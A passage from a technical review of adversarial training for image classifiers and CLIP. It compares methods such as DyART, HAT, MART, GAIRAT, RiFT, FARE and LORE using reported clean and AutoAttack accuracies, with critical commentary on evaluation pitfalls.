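| Search for the boundary instead of linear estimate | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

Brooks and colleagues conclude that starting with ordinary training and using the exponential penalty both help. The AutoAttack results barely support this, because every variant except DyART has almost no robustness. A fall from 49.26% to 0.13% under a stronger set of attacks is a clear sign of gradient masking.

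The linear estimate divides φ by ‖∇ₓφ‖, and the older method treats the denominator as a constant when it computes the update. A network can then appear to enlarge its margins by multiplying all its scores by ten, which increases the numerator tenfold without moving the boundary. Large scores also make the gradient of the cross-entropy vanish, which would explain why APGD-CE fails. Brooks and colleagues suspect that DyART succeeds because it computes the gradient of the margin more accurately. This seems right, but their evidence is indirect because they did not test the older method with only the accurate gradient added. DyART also lost 16 points of clean accuracy in their experiment.

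### Directions in which the boundary moves

An image has a different margin in each direction. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) measured margins separately for coarse (low-frequency) and fine (high-frequency) image patterns. It found that networks' boundaries lie close to the data only in directions that help tell the training classes apart. In an artificial dataset with 100 dimensions, only one of which carried information about the label, the median margin was 2.5 in that direction and 12.4 across all the others.

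Networks trained on ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in the training images, the small margins largely moved to the high frequencies, so the pattern comes mainly from the data rather than the network's design.

Fine-tuning can also erase a boundary, which apparently lasts only as long as the training data contain the features that support it. A network trained on CIFAR-10, where both coarse and fine patterns carry information, stopped responding to high-frequency changes after a few more passes on images without the high frequencies. Its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell by only about 3 points, even though the original network had classified just 27.45% of the filtered images correctly.

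Adversarial training has a similar but less direct effect. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations produced during training were almost entirely low-frequency, yet the margins grew most at high frequencies. A second artificial dataset suggests how this can happen. Its classes could be separated by a simple feature in one direction or by a complicated alternating pattern in another. While the simple feature was very small, the network used the alternating pattern, but once the feature's size passed 0.5, the network abruptly switched to it. Moving the training points slightly can therefore change the boundary in a direction in which no point moved. This makes it hard to predict from the perturbations alone which features a model will lose.

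The number of training images replaced with adversarial versions also matters. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced 100 training images this way, kept the correct labels, and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 that had 90% test accuracy. Its accuracy stayed at 90%. The boundary moved far from those 100 images in the direction of the original attack, but changed much less around 1,000 unmodified images. This shows that fine-tuning easily reshapes a boundary locally, and suggests that a small fine-tuning set may protect little beyond its own examples. A large margin in the old attack direction also doesn't rule out a small margin in a new direction.

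### Excessive margins and clean accuracy

Enlarging the margin of one class can shrink the margin of a neighbouring class. Suppose a cat image and a dog image lie 3ε apart, with the boundary between them, and an attacker has budget ε. Both images are protected if the boundary is between ε and 2ε from the cat. If training pushes it to 2.5ε from the cat, the cat gains no further protection, but the dog becomes vulnerable. The model would also label a new, unaltered dog image at 2.2ε from the cat as "cat". Clean accuracy therefore falls when training enlarges a margin beyond the budget in a direction that leads to another class.

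Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, report that adversarial training increases the margins along certain adversarial directions more than robustness requires, and they blame this excess for the loss of clean accuracy. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, give a similar diagnosis and also try to limit the growth.

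Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's remedy, Helper-based Adversarial Training (HAT), limits how far the boundary moves from the original image. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) describes it as TRADES with an extra term. When PGD finds a perturbation δ for an image x, HAT also trains on a helper image x + 2δ, twice as far from the original. *HALO* (2025) explains that the helper's label is the answer an ordinarily trained network gives at x + δ, which is usually wrong. TRADES pushes the boundary beyond x + δ, and the helper image pulls it back to before x + 2δ.

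*Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) lists 86.12% clean accuracy and 51.75% under AutoAttack for a wide network trained with HAT. The TRADES network that Croce and Hein tested had 84.92% and 53.08%. HAT therefore gains about a point of clean accuracy and loses about a point of robustness, whereas Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli claim an improvement without a loss of robustness. The comparison is rough because the two networks come from separate studies with different training settings. HAT's robustness probably falls faster at budgets above the one used in training, because the method trains the model to assign a different class to images that people still recognize, such as a cat altered by 16/255.

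A single summary of the margins can hide these effects. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that ordinary training raises the smallest margin but lowers the average, and proposes a training penalty that raises the average. Neither number determines robust accuracy, which depends on the share of images whose margins exceed the budget. For example, if the budget is 4, three images with margins of 3, 3 and 3 are all vulnerable. With margins of 1, 5 and 5, the minimum is smaller but two images are protected, and with margins of 1, 1 and 20, the average is highest but only one is protected.

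### The label decides which way the boundary moves

HAT uses a wrong label to pull the boundary inwards. A single training step in the two-feature example has the same effect. The original classifier misclassifies the adversarial point (0.6, −0.2) as "dog", and training on that point with the label "dog" changes the weights to about (0.21, 2.10). This reduces the clean cat's margin from 0.36 to 0.27, whereas training with the label "cat" raised it to 0.44. The classifier still classifies the clean cat correctly, but the probability it assigns to "cat" drops from 71% to 65%.

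Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, uses this drop in confidence to make a model forget particular training images. The method, Adversarial Machine Unlearning, finds an adversarial example close to each image to be forgotten and fine-tunes the model on that example, labeled with the model's own wrong prediction. The model becomes less confident about the original image, as it would be about an image it had never seen. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny reports that fine-tuning on such examples has only a limited effect on test accuracy. After the method removed a random 10% of CIFAR-10, strong attacks for detecting whether an image was in the training set did no better than guessing.

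The small effect on test accuracy makes sense because the model already assigns these labels and the examples lie close to the existing boundary, so the update can fit them with small local changes. But test accuracy also stayed the same when Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues fine-tuned on 100 adversarial images with correct labels, which moved the boundary outwards. Stable clean accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning is therefore almost no evidence of whether the model has become more or less robust. Developers who let the model label newly generated training data should especially check its robustness, since the model's mistakes become training targets.

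### Fragile features and spurious ones

In the two-feature example, adversarial training shifted weight to the feature that survived the attack. This is good only if that feature really indicates the class. Suppose a classifier must tell water birds from land birds, and most water birds in the training photographs appear against water. The background is a spurious feature, since it predicts the label in the training data but not necessarily elsewhere. The background may also be harder to disguise with small pixel changes than the bird's shape, in which case adversarial training would make the model rely on the background more.

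Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) analyse when this happens, in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. In their data model, a core feature always agrees with the label, and a spurious feature agrees with it in only a share ζ of the training data. They train a linear classifier on clean data, perturb the data against it in one step, and train a second classifier on the perturbed data. They then test both classifiers on data in which the spurious feature carries no information.

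The effect depends on the threat model. Perturbations with a cap on their Euclidean length generally increased reliance on the spurious feature or made little difference. When the cap applied to each number in the perturbation, the result depended on the data. Reliance fell when the spurious feature's correlation with the label was only moderate. When the correlation was very strong, reliance fell if the core feature was easier to separate into two classes, and rose if the spurious feature was easier to separate.

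A rough calculation explains the results when the cap limits the change to each number separately. Suppose the core feature averages 1 in the direction of the correct label, while the spurious feature has size 2 but agrees with the label only 60% of the time. The spurious feature then averages 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. A perturbation that lowers each average by 0.1 removes 10% of the core signal and 25% of the spurious signal, so the second classifier should rely more on the core feature. If the spurious feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, its average is 1.8 and it loses only about 6%, so the second classifier should rely more on the spurious feature instead. A Euclidean cap concentrates the perturbation on the features with the largest weights. In this model, the first classifier gives the core feature more weight relative to its average signal, so the core feature loses the larger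 share under that cap.

Wang and colleagues confirmed the pattern on artificial data with two features, and found a similar pattern when they regenerated the perturbations at every training step. They did not test deep networks or photographs, where a feature's separability is hard to measure. Developers therefore can't use the analysis to predict what fine-tuning will do to a particular image classifier, but it gives them reason to test the classifier on groups where the usual correlations fail, such as water birds photographed on land.

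## Which examples should get the training effort?

PGD training attacks every image for the same number of steps and gives every adversarial example the same weight in the average loss. Some of this effort achieves little, because images far from the decision boundary are already safe and some pairs of images cannot both be protected at the chosen budget ε. For example, if a cat image and a dog image lie 1.5ε apart, no boundary can be at least ε away from both. Training on a dog image mislabelled as a cat does harm, because it teaches the model to classify the images around it as cats too.

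The loss already shifts some of the training effort towards difficult images. In the two-feature example, the update multiplied the adversarial point by 0.525, the probability of a wrong answer. An example that the model classified correctly with 99% probability would have been multiplied by 0.01, about a fiftieth as much. A rule for choosing examples has to improve on this weighting, even though vulnerable, unprotectable and mislabelled images can all have a high loss.

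### Extra weight on misclassified images

*Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* describes the experiment that led Wang, Zou and colleagues to propose Misclassification Aware Adversarial Training (MART) in 2020. They took a PGD-trained network with 87% training accuracy and selected the 13% of training images that it misclassified. Leaving these images unperturbed during adversarial training sharply reduced the final robustness, while leaving an equal number of correctly classified images unperturbed reduced it only slightly.

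With p(x) for the predicted probabilities on the clean image x and x′ for its adversarial version, the MART loss is

−log p_y(x′) − log(1 − max over k ≠ y of p_k(x′)) + 6 · (1 − p_y(x)) · KL( p(x), p(x′) ).

*Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) takes the weight of 6 from the original paper. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, and the second penalises confidence in the most probable wrong class. In the earlier three-class example, cross-entropy alone gave the correctly classified point a higher loss than the misclassified one. With the second term added, the misclassified point has the higher loss, 1.49 against 1.27.

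The last term resembles the one in TRADES, but its weight depends on the clean image. An image with 90% probability on the correct class gets a weight of 0.6, and one with 20% gets 4.8. This worsens a known weakness of TRADES, because the pull towards a wrong clean prediction is now strongest for the worst mistakes. *A3T* (2022) takes nearly the opposite approach. It attributes misclassification to nearby images of other classes, and trains on lower-loss points around misclassified images to reduce their influence on the boundary.

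### Weighting by the number of attack steps

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, weight the whole adversarial loss by how easily PGD defeats each image. They argue that even large networks lack the capacity to fit all the adversarial examples, so the many secure images crowd out the few vulnerable ones. Their method, GAIRAT, counts the number of PGD steps κ, out of a maximum of K, at which the model still gives the right answer. The weight before normalisation is

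ω = ( 1 + tanh( λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K) ) ) / 2,

where λ shifts the point at which the weight starts to fall. With λ = 0 and K = 10, the weight is nearly 1 for an image that the model misclassifies before the attack, 0.98 for κ = 3, 0.5 for κ = 5 and 0.02 for κ = 7. An image that survives all ten steps gets about 0.00005, so it practically drops out of training. Images that are misclassified from the start get the most weight, and the method makes no attempt to find out whether their labels are wrong.

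The table compares wide networks at the end of training on CIFAR-10. The last column comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* by Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), who multiplied the class scores by ten while running the same 40-step attack with five random starts.

| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | 40-step PGD, 5 starts | Same, scores × 10 |
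|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.62% | 46.73% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| GAIRAT | 85.49% | 53.76% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

GAIRAT gains seven points of accuracy under 20-step PGD, but its lowest accuracy in the table is 43.27%, almost three points below the lowest for ordinary PGD training. Running more steps would not have exposed this weakness, since 200 fine steps barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy.

### Why reweighting can mislead PGD

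Multiplying all the scores by ten changes the direction of the attack. PGD raises the cross-entropy by pushing up the score of each wrong class in proportion to its probability. Suppose one wrong class has a score of 0.9 and the other eight have 0.5. The leading wrong class then gets only 16% of the upward push, and the rest goes to classes less likely to overtake the correct one. Multiplying the scores by ten raises the leading wrong class's share to 87%.

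Hitaj and colleagues attribute the result to gradient masking and argue that scaling restores a gradient that had faded. But if the gradient had faded because the scores were too large, restoring it would take a multiplier below one, so closely spaced scores seem a better explanation. GAIRAT probably produces them because its near-zero weight on secure images removes the incentive to separate their scores. PGD then wastes more of its perturbation, and measured robustness rises without any increase in the margins. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues concede that GAIRAT resists PGD very well but not all other attacks equally well.

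### An attacker who picks the easiest images

Robust accuracy normally counts every test image once, but a real attacker may concentrate on vulnerable ones. Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?*, multiply the loss on each adversarial example by

exp(−a · m),

where m is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of a wrong one, and a sets how strongly the weights differ. They call the weights learnable because they change along with the model, although the formula is fixed and the developer chooses a.

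They also use this formula to weight the test images. With a = 2, a confidently misclassified image counts 55 times as much as a confidently correct one. A TRADES network had 53.38% accuracy under ordinary 20-step PGD and 19.78% under this weighting. Training with the weights raised the two figures to 54.10% and 23.62%. For PGD training, the weighted accuracy rose from 11.66% to 13.19%.

The fall from 53% to 20% comes entirely from weighting the images differently, since the perturbations are the same. An attacker free to choose any images would pick only those on which the attack succeeds, which would reduce the accuracy of any imperfect classifier to zero. The weighted figure is therefore useful only if the weights resemble the choices a real attacker can make. Without the weighting, the gain for TRADES was only 0.7 points, too little to rely on from a PGD test alone.

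### A separate budget for each image

Max-Margin Adversarial training (MMA), which Ding, Sharma and colleagues introduced, adapts the budget instead of the weight. Write R(xᵢ) for the margin of image i. MMA minimises

Σ over correct images of max(0, d − R(xᵢ)) + β · Σ over misclassified images of L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ),

where d is the largest margin worth enforcing and β balances the two sums. As in DyART, the gradient of the margin depends on the model's behaviour at the nearest boundary point. Each correctly classified image therefore trains at a distance equal to its current margin, so its budget grows as the model becomes more robust around it. Misclassified images are left alone until the model gets them right, so training doesn't attack images that it may never be able to protect. *A3T* makes the same observation, that MMA hardly perturbs misclassified images. Finding the boundary takes a search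 of its own, so an adaptive budget does not necessarily mean less computation.

### Stopping just past the boundary

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, argue that the worst point can be too difficult to learn from. If an image lies close to the boundary, PGD may carry it deep into a region full of images from another class. Their friendly adversarial training looks for the mildest convincing error instead:

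minimise L(θ, x′, y) subject to L(θ, x′, y) − min over k of L(θ, x′, k) ≥ ρ.

The constraint requires the prediction to fit some wrong class better than the correct one, by at least ρ. In practice, the attack runs PGD and stops a set number of steps, usually zero to three, after the model's first wrong answer. If the model never gives a wrong answer, PGD runs to the end.

This saves backward passes, particularly early in training, when a step or two is often enough. As the model becomes more robust, the attack needs more steps, so the examples get harder without a schedule and the saving shrinks.

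| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.30% | 45.80% |
| Friendly, 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% |
| Friendly, 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.61% |
| Friendly TRADES, 8/255 | 86.60% | 55.98% |
| Friendly TRADES, 16/255 | 84.39% | 57.12% |

At the usual budget, friendly training gains about two points of clean accuracy with little change in accuracy under PGD attack. Stopping early also allows training with a budget of 16/255, at which ordinary PGD training fails. Friendly training compares less well with PGD training when both methods use their best stopping point. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found it only 0.7 points behind under a 20-step PGD attack, but 5.1 points behind (46.14% against 51.28%) under a 40-step attack with five starts.

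### What AutoAttack found

RobustBench lists CIFAR-10 networks trained with four of these methods. The table sets them beside networks trained without the selection rule.

| Network | Extra images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust self-training | yes | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| GAIRAT | yes | 89.4% | 59.6% |
| MART | yes | 87.5% | 56.3% |
| TRADES | no | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| Friendly TRADES | no | 84.5% | 53.5% |
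| PGD | no | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| MMA | no | 84.4% | 41.4% |

None of the four methods, GAIRAT, MART, MMA and Friendly TRADES, shows a clear gain in robustness. Robust self-training uses a loss like that of TRADES and adds images that a model has labelled. GAIRAT and MART also use extra images here, and GAIRAT is practically level with robust self-training while MART is three points behind it. MMA trails PGD training, though its narrower network may account for some of the gap. Friendly TRADES is 0.4 points ahead of TRADES. Small gaps mean little because training settings differ between the networks.

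### Attacking a quarter of each batch

Selection can also aim directly at saving computation. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, run ten-step PGD on only 25% of the images in each batch and train on the rest unperturbed. Their main rule picks images with a probability proportional to

1 / (|s| + a small constant),

where s is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. Because the formula uses the absolute value, it passes over confidently misclassified images as well as confidently correct ones. This should reduce the number of attacks on mislabelled images, to which GAIRAT would give full weight. A second rule favours images whose gradients point in the same direction as the average gradient of the batch.

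| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 89.27% | 11.55% |
| PGD on all images | 78.73% | 38.02% |
| PGD on a random 25% | 71.28% | 30.23% |
| PGD on 25%, near the boundary | 79.32% | 40.25% |
| PGD on 25%, matching gradients | 73.48% | 32.19% |

Choosing images near the boundary beats choosing at random by ten points and also beats attacking every image. The time saving is a modest 22%, from 255.62 minutes of training to 198.53, although Ye and colleagues call it nearly twofold.

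Several of the accuracies look odd. Attacking a random quarter of the images should lower clean accuracy less than attacking all of them, but here it lowers it by seven points more. Full PGD training also does much worse than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reached with a larger network, which suggests the baseline was poorly trained. Ye and colleagues name AutoAttack among their tests but report only PGD results. The gain over full PGD training needs to be tested with AutoAttack, given what happened to GAIRAT, which also concentrates on images near the boundary.

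### Larger budgets for rare classes

In many real collections, a few classes supply most of the images. Training then favours the common classes and lets their regions encroach on the rare ones, which an attacker is free to target. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, counter this with a method called RobustLT, which gives rare classes a larger training budget:

ε_y = (1 − c)ε + cε · √(log K_y) / A.

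Here K_y is the size of the most common class divided by the size of class y, A is the average of √(log K) over all training images, and c, between 0 and 1, controls how much the budgets differ. The average budget stays at ε. Suppose the sizes of the ten CIFAR-10 classes fall by a constant factor from one class to the next, from 5,000 images to 100. With c = 0.3 and ε = 8/255, the most common class gets 5.6/255 and the rarest gets 12.9/255. The larger budget pushes the boundary away from the rare class, which deliberately uses the excess margin that lowers clean accuracy on balanced data. RobustLT also raises all the budgets gradually from zero early in training, so the adversarial examples change less abruptly between updates.

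Zhang, Guo and colleagues tested RobustLT with six training methods on a version of CIFAR-10 with this imbalance. It raised average accuracy under AutoAttack for all six, by between 0.1 and 2.9 points. With PGD training, accuracy under attack rose from 26.15% to 27.49%, and clean accuracy rose from 58.25% to 61.59%. With AT-BSL, the strongest of the six, accuracy under attack rose from 34.57% to 37.49%. AT-BSL combines PGD training with image augmentation and a loss that corrects for class frequency. Even without RobustLT, it beats plain PGD training by about eight points, much more than the adapted budgets add to any method.

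RobustLT still runs a full attack on every image, so it saves no attack steps. Its gains under AutoAttack make it the best-supported of these rules for improving robustness, but only when some classes have more images than others. A likely reason is that unequal class frequencies are a known flaw in the training distribution, whereas the importance of a single image has to be inferred from the current model's mistakes. For saving computation, stopping the attack early has better support than attacking a subset, since friendly TRADES kept its robustness under AutoAttack.

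## Can a pretrained model be made robust by fine-tuning alone?

Most of the networks compared so far were trained against attacks from the start. On small image benchmarks, a short run of PGD training makes an ordinary pretrained classifier about as robust as full adversarial training does. This works less well for models that link images with text, because fine-tuning on one dataset damages abilities the model learned from a much larger one.

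### Ten passes of PGD training

Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, trained a wide residual network for 200 passes over clean CIFAR-10 images, then fine-tuned it with ten passes of PGD training. They varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, on a schedule they call "slow start, fast decay". The rate starts low so that the network can adjust to adversarial examples without losing what it learned from the clean images. It rises over the first few passes, then drops quickly to limit overfitting. When they compared six schedules, holding the rate constant for longer before each cut raised robustness on the training images but lowered it on the test images.

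The fine-tuned network had 88.15% clean accuracy and 51.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. A similar network trained against PGD from scratch scored 87.25% and 45.84% on the same measures. Fine-tuning was about eleven times faster, taking 486 minutes rather than 5,418, but this excludes the ordinary training that came first. Ordinary training takes about 780 minutes on a similar network, so a developer without a pretrained model would finish about four times faster.

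On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 2/255, Jeddi and colleagues fine-tuned a publicly available ResNet-50 in 32 hours, whereas PGD training took about 280 hours. Fine-tuning reached 69.5% clean and 43.0% robust accuracy, while PGD training reached 68.0% and 45.0%. The starting model affected accuracy more than the choice between fine-tuning and PGD training. A ResNet-50 first trained on about a billion weakly labelled images reached 74.5% clean and 50.5% robust accuracy after the same fine-tuning on ImageNet alone.

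Jeddi and colleagues tested only with PGD. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues later tested the approach with AutoAttack, after 20 passes of fine-tuning, in *Mitigating Feature Gap for Adversarial Robustness by Feature Disentanglement*. The table gives their results for wide residual networks on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD from scratch | 86.35% | 49.57% | 45.81% |
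| TRADES from scratch | 85.68% | 52.53% | 49.22% |
| Plain adversarial fine-tuning | 87.42% | 53.57% | 48.49% |
| Fine-tuning with separated features | 88.08% | 56.12% | 51.62% |

Under AutoAttack, plain fine-tuning's lead over PGD training shrinks from 4.0 points to 2.7, and TRADES moves ahead of both. The PGD baseline is also weak. Zhou and colleagues report results for every network after its last training pass, when long adversarial training has often begun to overfit. The PGD-trained wide network in the DyART experiments had 53.20% accuracy under AutoAttack, more than any network in this table. The evidence therefore supports fine-tuning as a way to reach similar robustness with less training, but not as a way to reach greater robustness. On a smaller network, fine-tuning reduced the total training by a factor of 3.3, even counting the ordinary training.

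The last row of the table is Zhou and colleagues' method. It splits the network's internal features for an adversarial image into a part that supports the wrong answer and a part that should not, and pushes the two apart. It also pulls the second part towards the original network's features for the clean image. They designed it after noticing that the distance between clean and adversarial features grows during fine-tuning. But that distance can't fully explain poor robustness, because a rival method, ARREST, ended with nearly twice the distance of plain fine-tuning and was still slightly more robust under AutoAttack on the smaller network.

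### Starting from a robust model

A developer can also work in the opposite order, by training against attacks first and then fine-tuning on clean images to win back accuracy. Zhu, Hu and colleagues, in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, do this with a method called RiFT, which changes only the layer that matters least for robustness. To find it, they measure how much damage a small change to each layer's weights could do. If R is the robust loss and θᵢ holds the weights of layer i, the layer's criticality is

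max over Δθᵢ of R(θ + Δθᵢ) − R(θ), with ‖Δθᵢ‖ ≤ 0.1‖θᵢ‖.

The layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 differed greatly in how much changing them could reduce robustness. The worst change to one layer raised the robust loss by 0.09 and lowered robust accuracy by 2.86 points, while the worst change to another raised the loss by 12.94 and lowered robust accuracy by 53.03 points.

RiFT fine-tunes the least critical layer on clean images for ten passes and leaves the rest of the network fixed. It then mixes the old and new weights,

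θ_α = (1 − α)θ_old + αθ_new,

and chooses the α that gives the highest clean accuracy while robust accuracy drops by no more than 0.1 points. The definition of criticality gives an upper bound on how much the robust loss can rise if the layer changes by at most 10%. In practice, Zhu and colleagues estimate the criticality with fixed adversarial examples and don't enforce the 10% limit during fine-tuning, so the bound doesn't cover the final network. Its robustness depends on the check at the end.

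On CIFAR-10, RiFT raised the clean accuracy of the ResNet-18 from 81.46% to 83.44%, and that of a wide network from 87.41% to 87.89%. Accuracy under ten-step PGD changed by at most 0.02 points in both cases, which the rule for choosing α more or less ensures.

Fine-tuning other parts of the ResNet-18 gave almost the same clean accuracy but less robustness.

| Weights updated | Clean | Ten-step PGD |
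|---|---|---|
| All layers | 83.56% | 52.66% |
| Last layer | 83.35% | 52.75% |
| Most critical layer | 83.36% | 52.48% |
| Least critical layer | 83.44% | 53.65% |
| Two least critical layers | 83.41% | 52.47% |

This comparison is probably biased toward the least critical layer, because the rule for α seems to have been applied only to that layer. Every other row lost about a point of robustness, which the rule would not have allowed. The last row is also hard for the theory to explain, because adding the second least critical layer did as much harm as updating the most critical one. Criticality is measured for each layer with the others held fixed, so it doesn't show what happens when two change together.

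Zhou and colleagues got much smaller gains from RiFT. On their ResNet-18, it raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.43% to 84.49%, with AutoAttack accuracy at 43.66%. Plain adversarial fine-tuning of an ordinary ResNet-18 reached 83.93% clean accuracy and 45.48% AutoAttack accuracy. It took 1,330 seconds, including the ordinary training, while RiFT and the adversarial training before it took 4,690 seconds. RiFT is therefore mainly useful to someone who already has a robust network and wants slightly better clean accuracy.

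### What ordinary fine-tuning does to robustness

People often fine-tune a pretrained model for their own task on clean images, without checking its robustness. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues tracked how this affects the robustness of a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million images. They fine-tuned it on five datasets with seven methods and attacked it throughout with 15-step PGD. They kept the perturbation budget to 1/255 because the model had no adversarial training.

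On Caltech-256, a set of images of everyday objects, clean accuracy rose to about 90% within 1,000 updates. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% around update 400, then fell to about 10% by the end. Li and colleagues suggest that the model first learns to use its general features for the new task, then gains its last few points of accuracy from fragile features. Stopping at the peak would sacrifice some clean accuracy, and robust accuracy would still be only about 25%.

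The seven fine-tuning methods differ in which weights they update. Full fine-tuning updates all of them, while linear probing trains only the final classifier. BitFit changes only the bias terms, which are constants added within each layer, and Compacter inserts small trainable blocks between existing layers. Li and colleagues scored each method by the area under the curve of its best combinations of accuracy and robustness.

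BitFit did best on CIFAR-10, scoring 0.21 against 0.11 for full fine-tuning and 0.06 for linear probing. Compacter did best on three harder datasets, but it led BitFit by only 0.01 on each. Li and colleagues take Compacter's results as evidence that harder tasks need changes deeper in the network, but such a small lead is a weak reason to choose a different method for those tasks. BitFit beat full fine-tuning on all five datasets, and Compacter beat it on all but CIFAR-10, which suggests that changing fewer weights can preserve more of whatever robustness the pretrained model has.

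Li and colleagues used a sixth dataset to test models on images in unfamiliar styles, such as sketches instead of photographs. Accuracy on these images levelled off instead of falling steeply, as it did under attack, so testing on unfamiliar styles wouldn't reveal the loss of adversarial robustness.

### Classifiers that compare images with text

CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, has no fixed list of classes. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a text encoder does the same for descriptions such as "a photo of a cat", and the model picks the description whose vector is most similar. It can therefore classify images from a new dataset without training on it, which is called zero-shot classification. With both kinds of vector scaled to length 1, the probability of description j is

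p(j | x) = exp(r(x)·sⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(r(x)·sₖ/τ),

where r(x) is the image vector, sⱼ is the text vector and the temperature τ controls how sharply the model favours the best match.

Undefended CLIP has almost no robustness. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) reports that its average accuracy over 16 datasets fell from 65.60% to 0.35% under attacks with a perturbation budget of 2/255. Fine-tuning has to make CLIP robust without destroying the match between images and texts that zero-shot classification depends on. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) attributes the failure of standard adversarial training on CLIP to the loss of this match.

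The first method designed for the problem was TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced. It keeps the text encoder fixed and trains the image encoder on

max over δ in Δ of −log p(y | x + δ),

where y is the correct description. This is PGD training with text vectors in place of an ordinary classifier's last layer. Because the text vectors don't move, the image encoder has to bring attacked images back to the positions that the words already occupy.

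TeCoA can still remove useful information from CLIP's embeddings, because its loss compares images only with the class names in the fine-tuning data. Suppose the vectors for "cat", "dog" and "indoors" are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and CLIP places a photograph of a cat on a sofa at (0.8, 0, 0.6). If fine-tuning on cats and dogs moves the photograph to (1, 0, 0), the TeCoA loss falls, because the similarity to "cat" rises from 0.8 to 1. But the similarity to "indoors" falls from 0.6 to 0, so the embedding no longer encodes that the cat is indoors.

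FARE, by Schlarmann and colleagues, avoids class names altogether. It needs only images and a frozen copy of the original encoder φ₀, and trains the new encoder φ on

max over δ in Δ of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖².

The attack moves the image vector as far as it can from its original position, and training pulls it back. Moving the cat photograph to (1, 0, 0) would now give a loss of 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4, so training penalizes discarding information about the sofa as well as the cat. FARE also limits how far the vector for the clean image moves, since δ = 0 is one of the allowed changes. But the loss counts only the change that moves the vector furthest, so the clean vector can drift a long way if the attacked one is even further from the original position.

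### A separate limit for clean images

Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, found that this drift is worst early in training and with large budgets. Their method keeps the FARE loss but adds a constraint on every clean image:

‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖² ≤ ρ‖φ₀(x)‖².

A smaller ρ keeps the encoder closer to the original, while a larger ρ lets it change more to become robust. With ρ = 0.1, the constraint would rule out the cat photograph's move because its squared distance is 0.4.

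Gradient descent can't enforce such a constraint directly, so LORE turns it into a penalty with an adjustable weight:

FARE loss + λ(x) · ( ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖² − ρ‖φ₀(x)‖² ).

A small network computes the weight λ(x) from the image's original vector. Training alternates between several updates of the encoder, which lower the total, and one update of the small network, which raises it. The weight therefore grows for images that violate the constraint and shrinks for those well within it. Khodabandeh and colleagues also tried a penalty with a fixed weight and got worse combinations of accuracy and robustness. They prove that, under the constraint, an image's cosine similarity to any text changes by at most 2√ρ. For ρ = 0.1 this bound is 0.63, which is loose on a scale from −1 to 1.

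One study fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 13 other datasets with the two versions of PGD from AutoAttack. Before fine-tuning, the model had 64.0% clean accuracy on these datasets and no robustness.

| Training budget | FARE, clean | LORE, clean | FARE, attacked at 2/255 | LORE, attacked at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60.0% | 60.5% | 17.0% | 20.8% |
| 2/255 | 54.1% | 57.0% | 26.7% | 29.6% |
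| 4/255 | 44.7% | 50.2% | 30.1% | 35.0% |

LORE has higher accuracy than FARE on both clean and attacked images at every budget, and its advantage in clean accuracy grows with the budget. It also works without any text. On DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, fine-tuning with LORE on ImageNet at 8/255 gave 80.5% clean accuracy and 21.8% under attack at 8/255, compared with 69.4% and 16.0% for FARE.

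Part of the measured gain in robustness from larger training budgets is not a real improvement. One of the 13 datasets, PCAM, contains tissue images in two classes. After fine-tuning at 4/255, FARE and LORE both score 50.0% on it without an attack and practically the same under attack at 2/255. A model that always gives the same answer would score this too, because an attack cannot change its answer. PCAM accounts for about 2.0 of the 3.4 points of robustness that FARE gains when the training budget rises from 2/255 to 4/255, and for 1.7 of LORE's 5.4.

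### Triangles along the attack path

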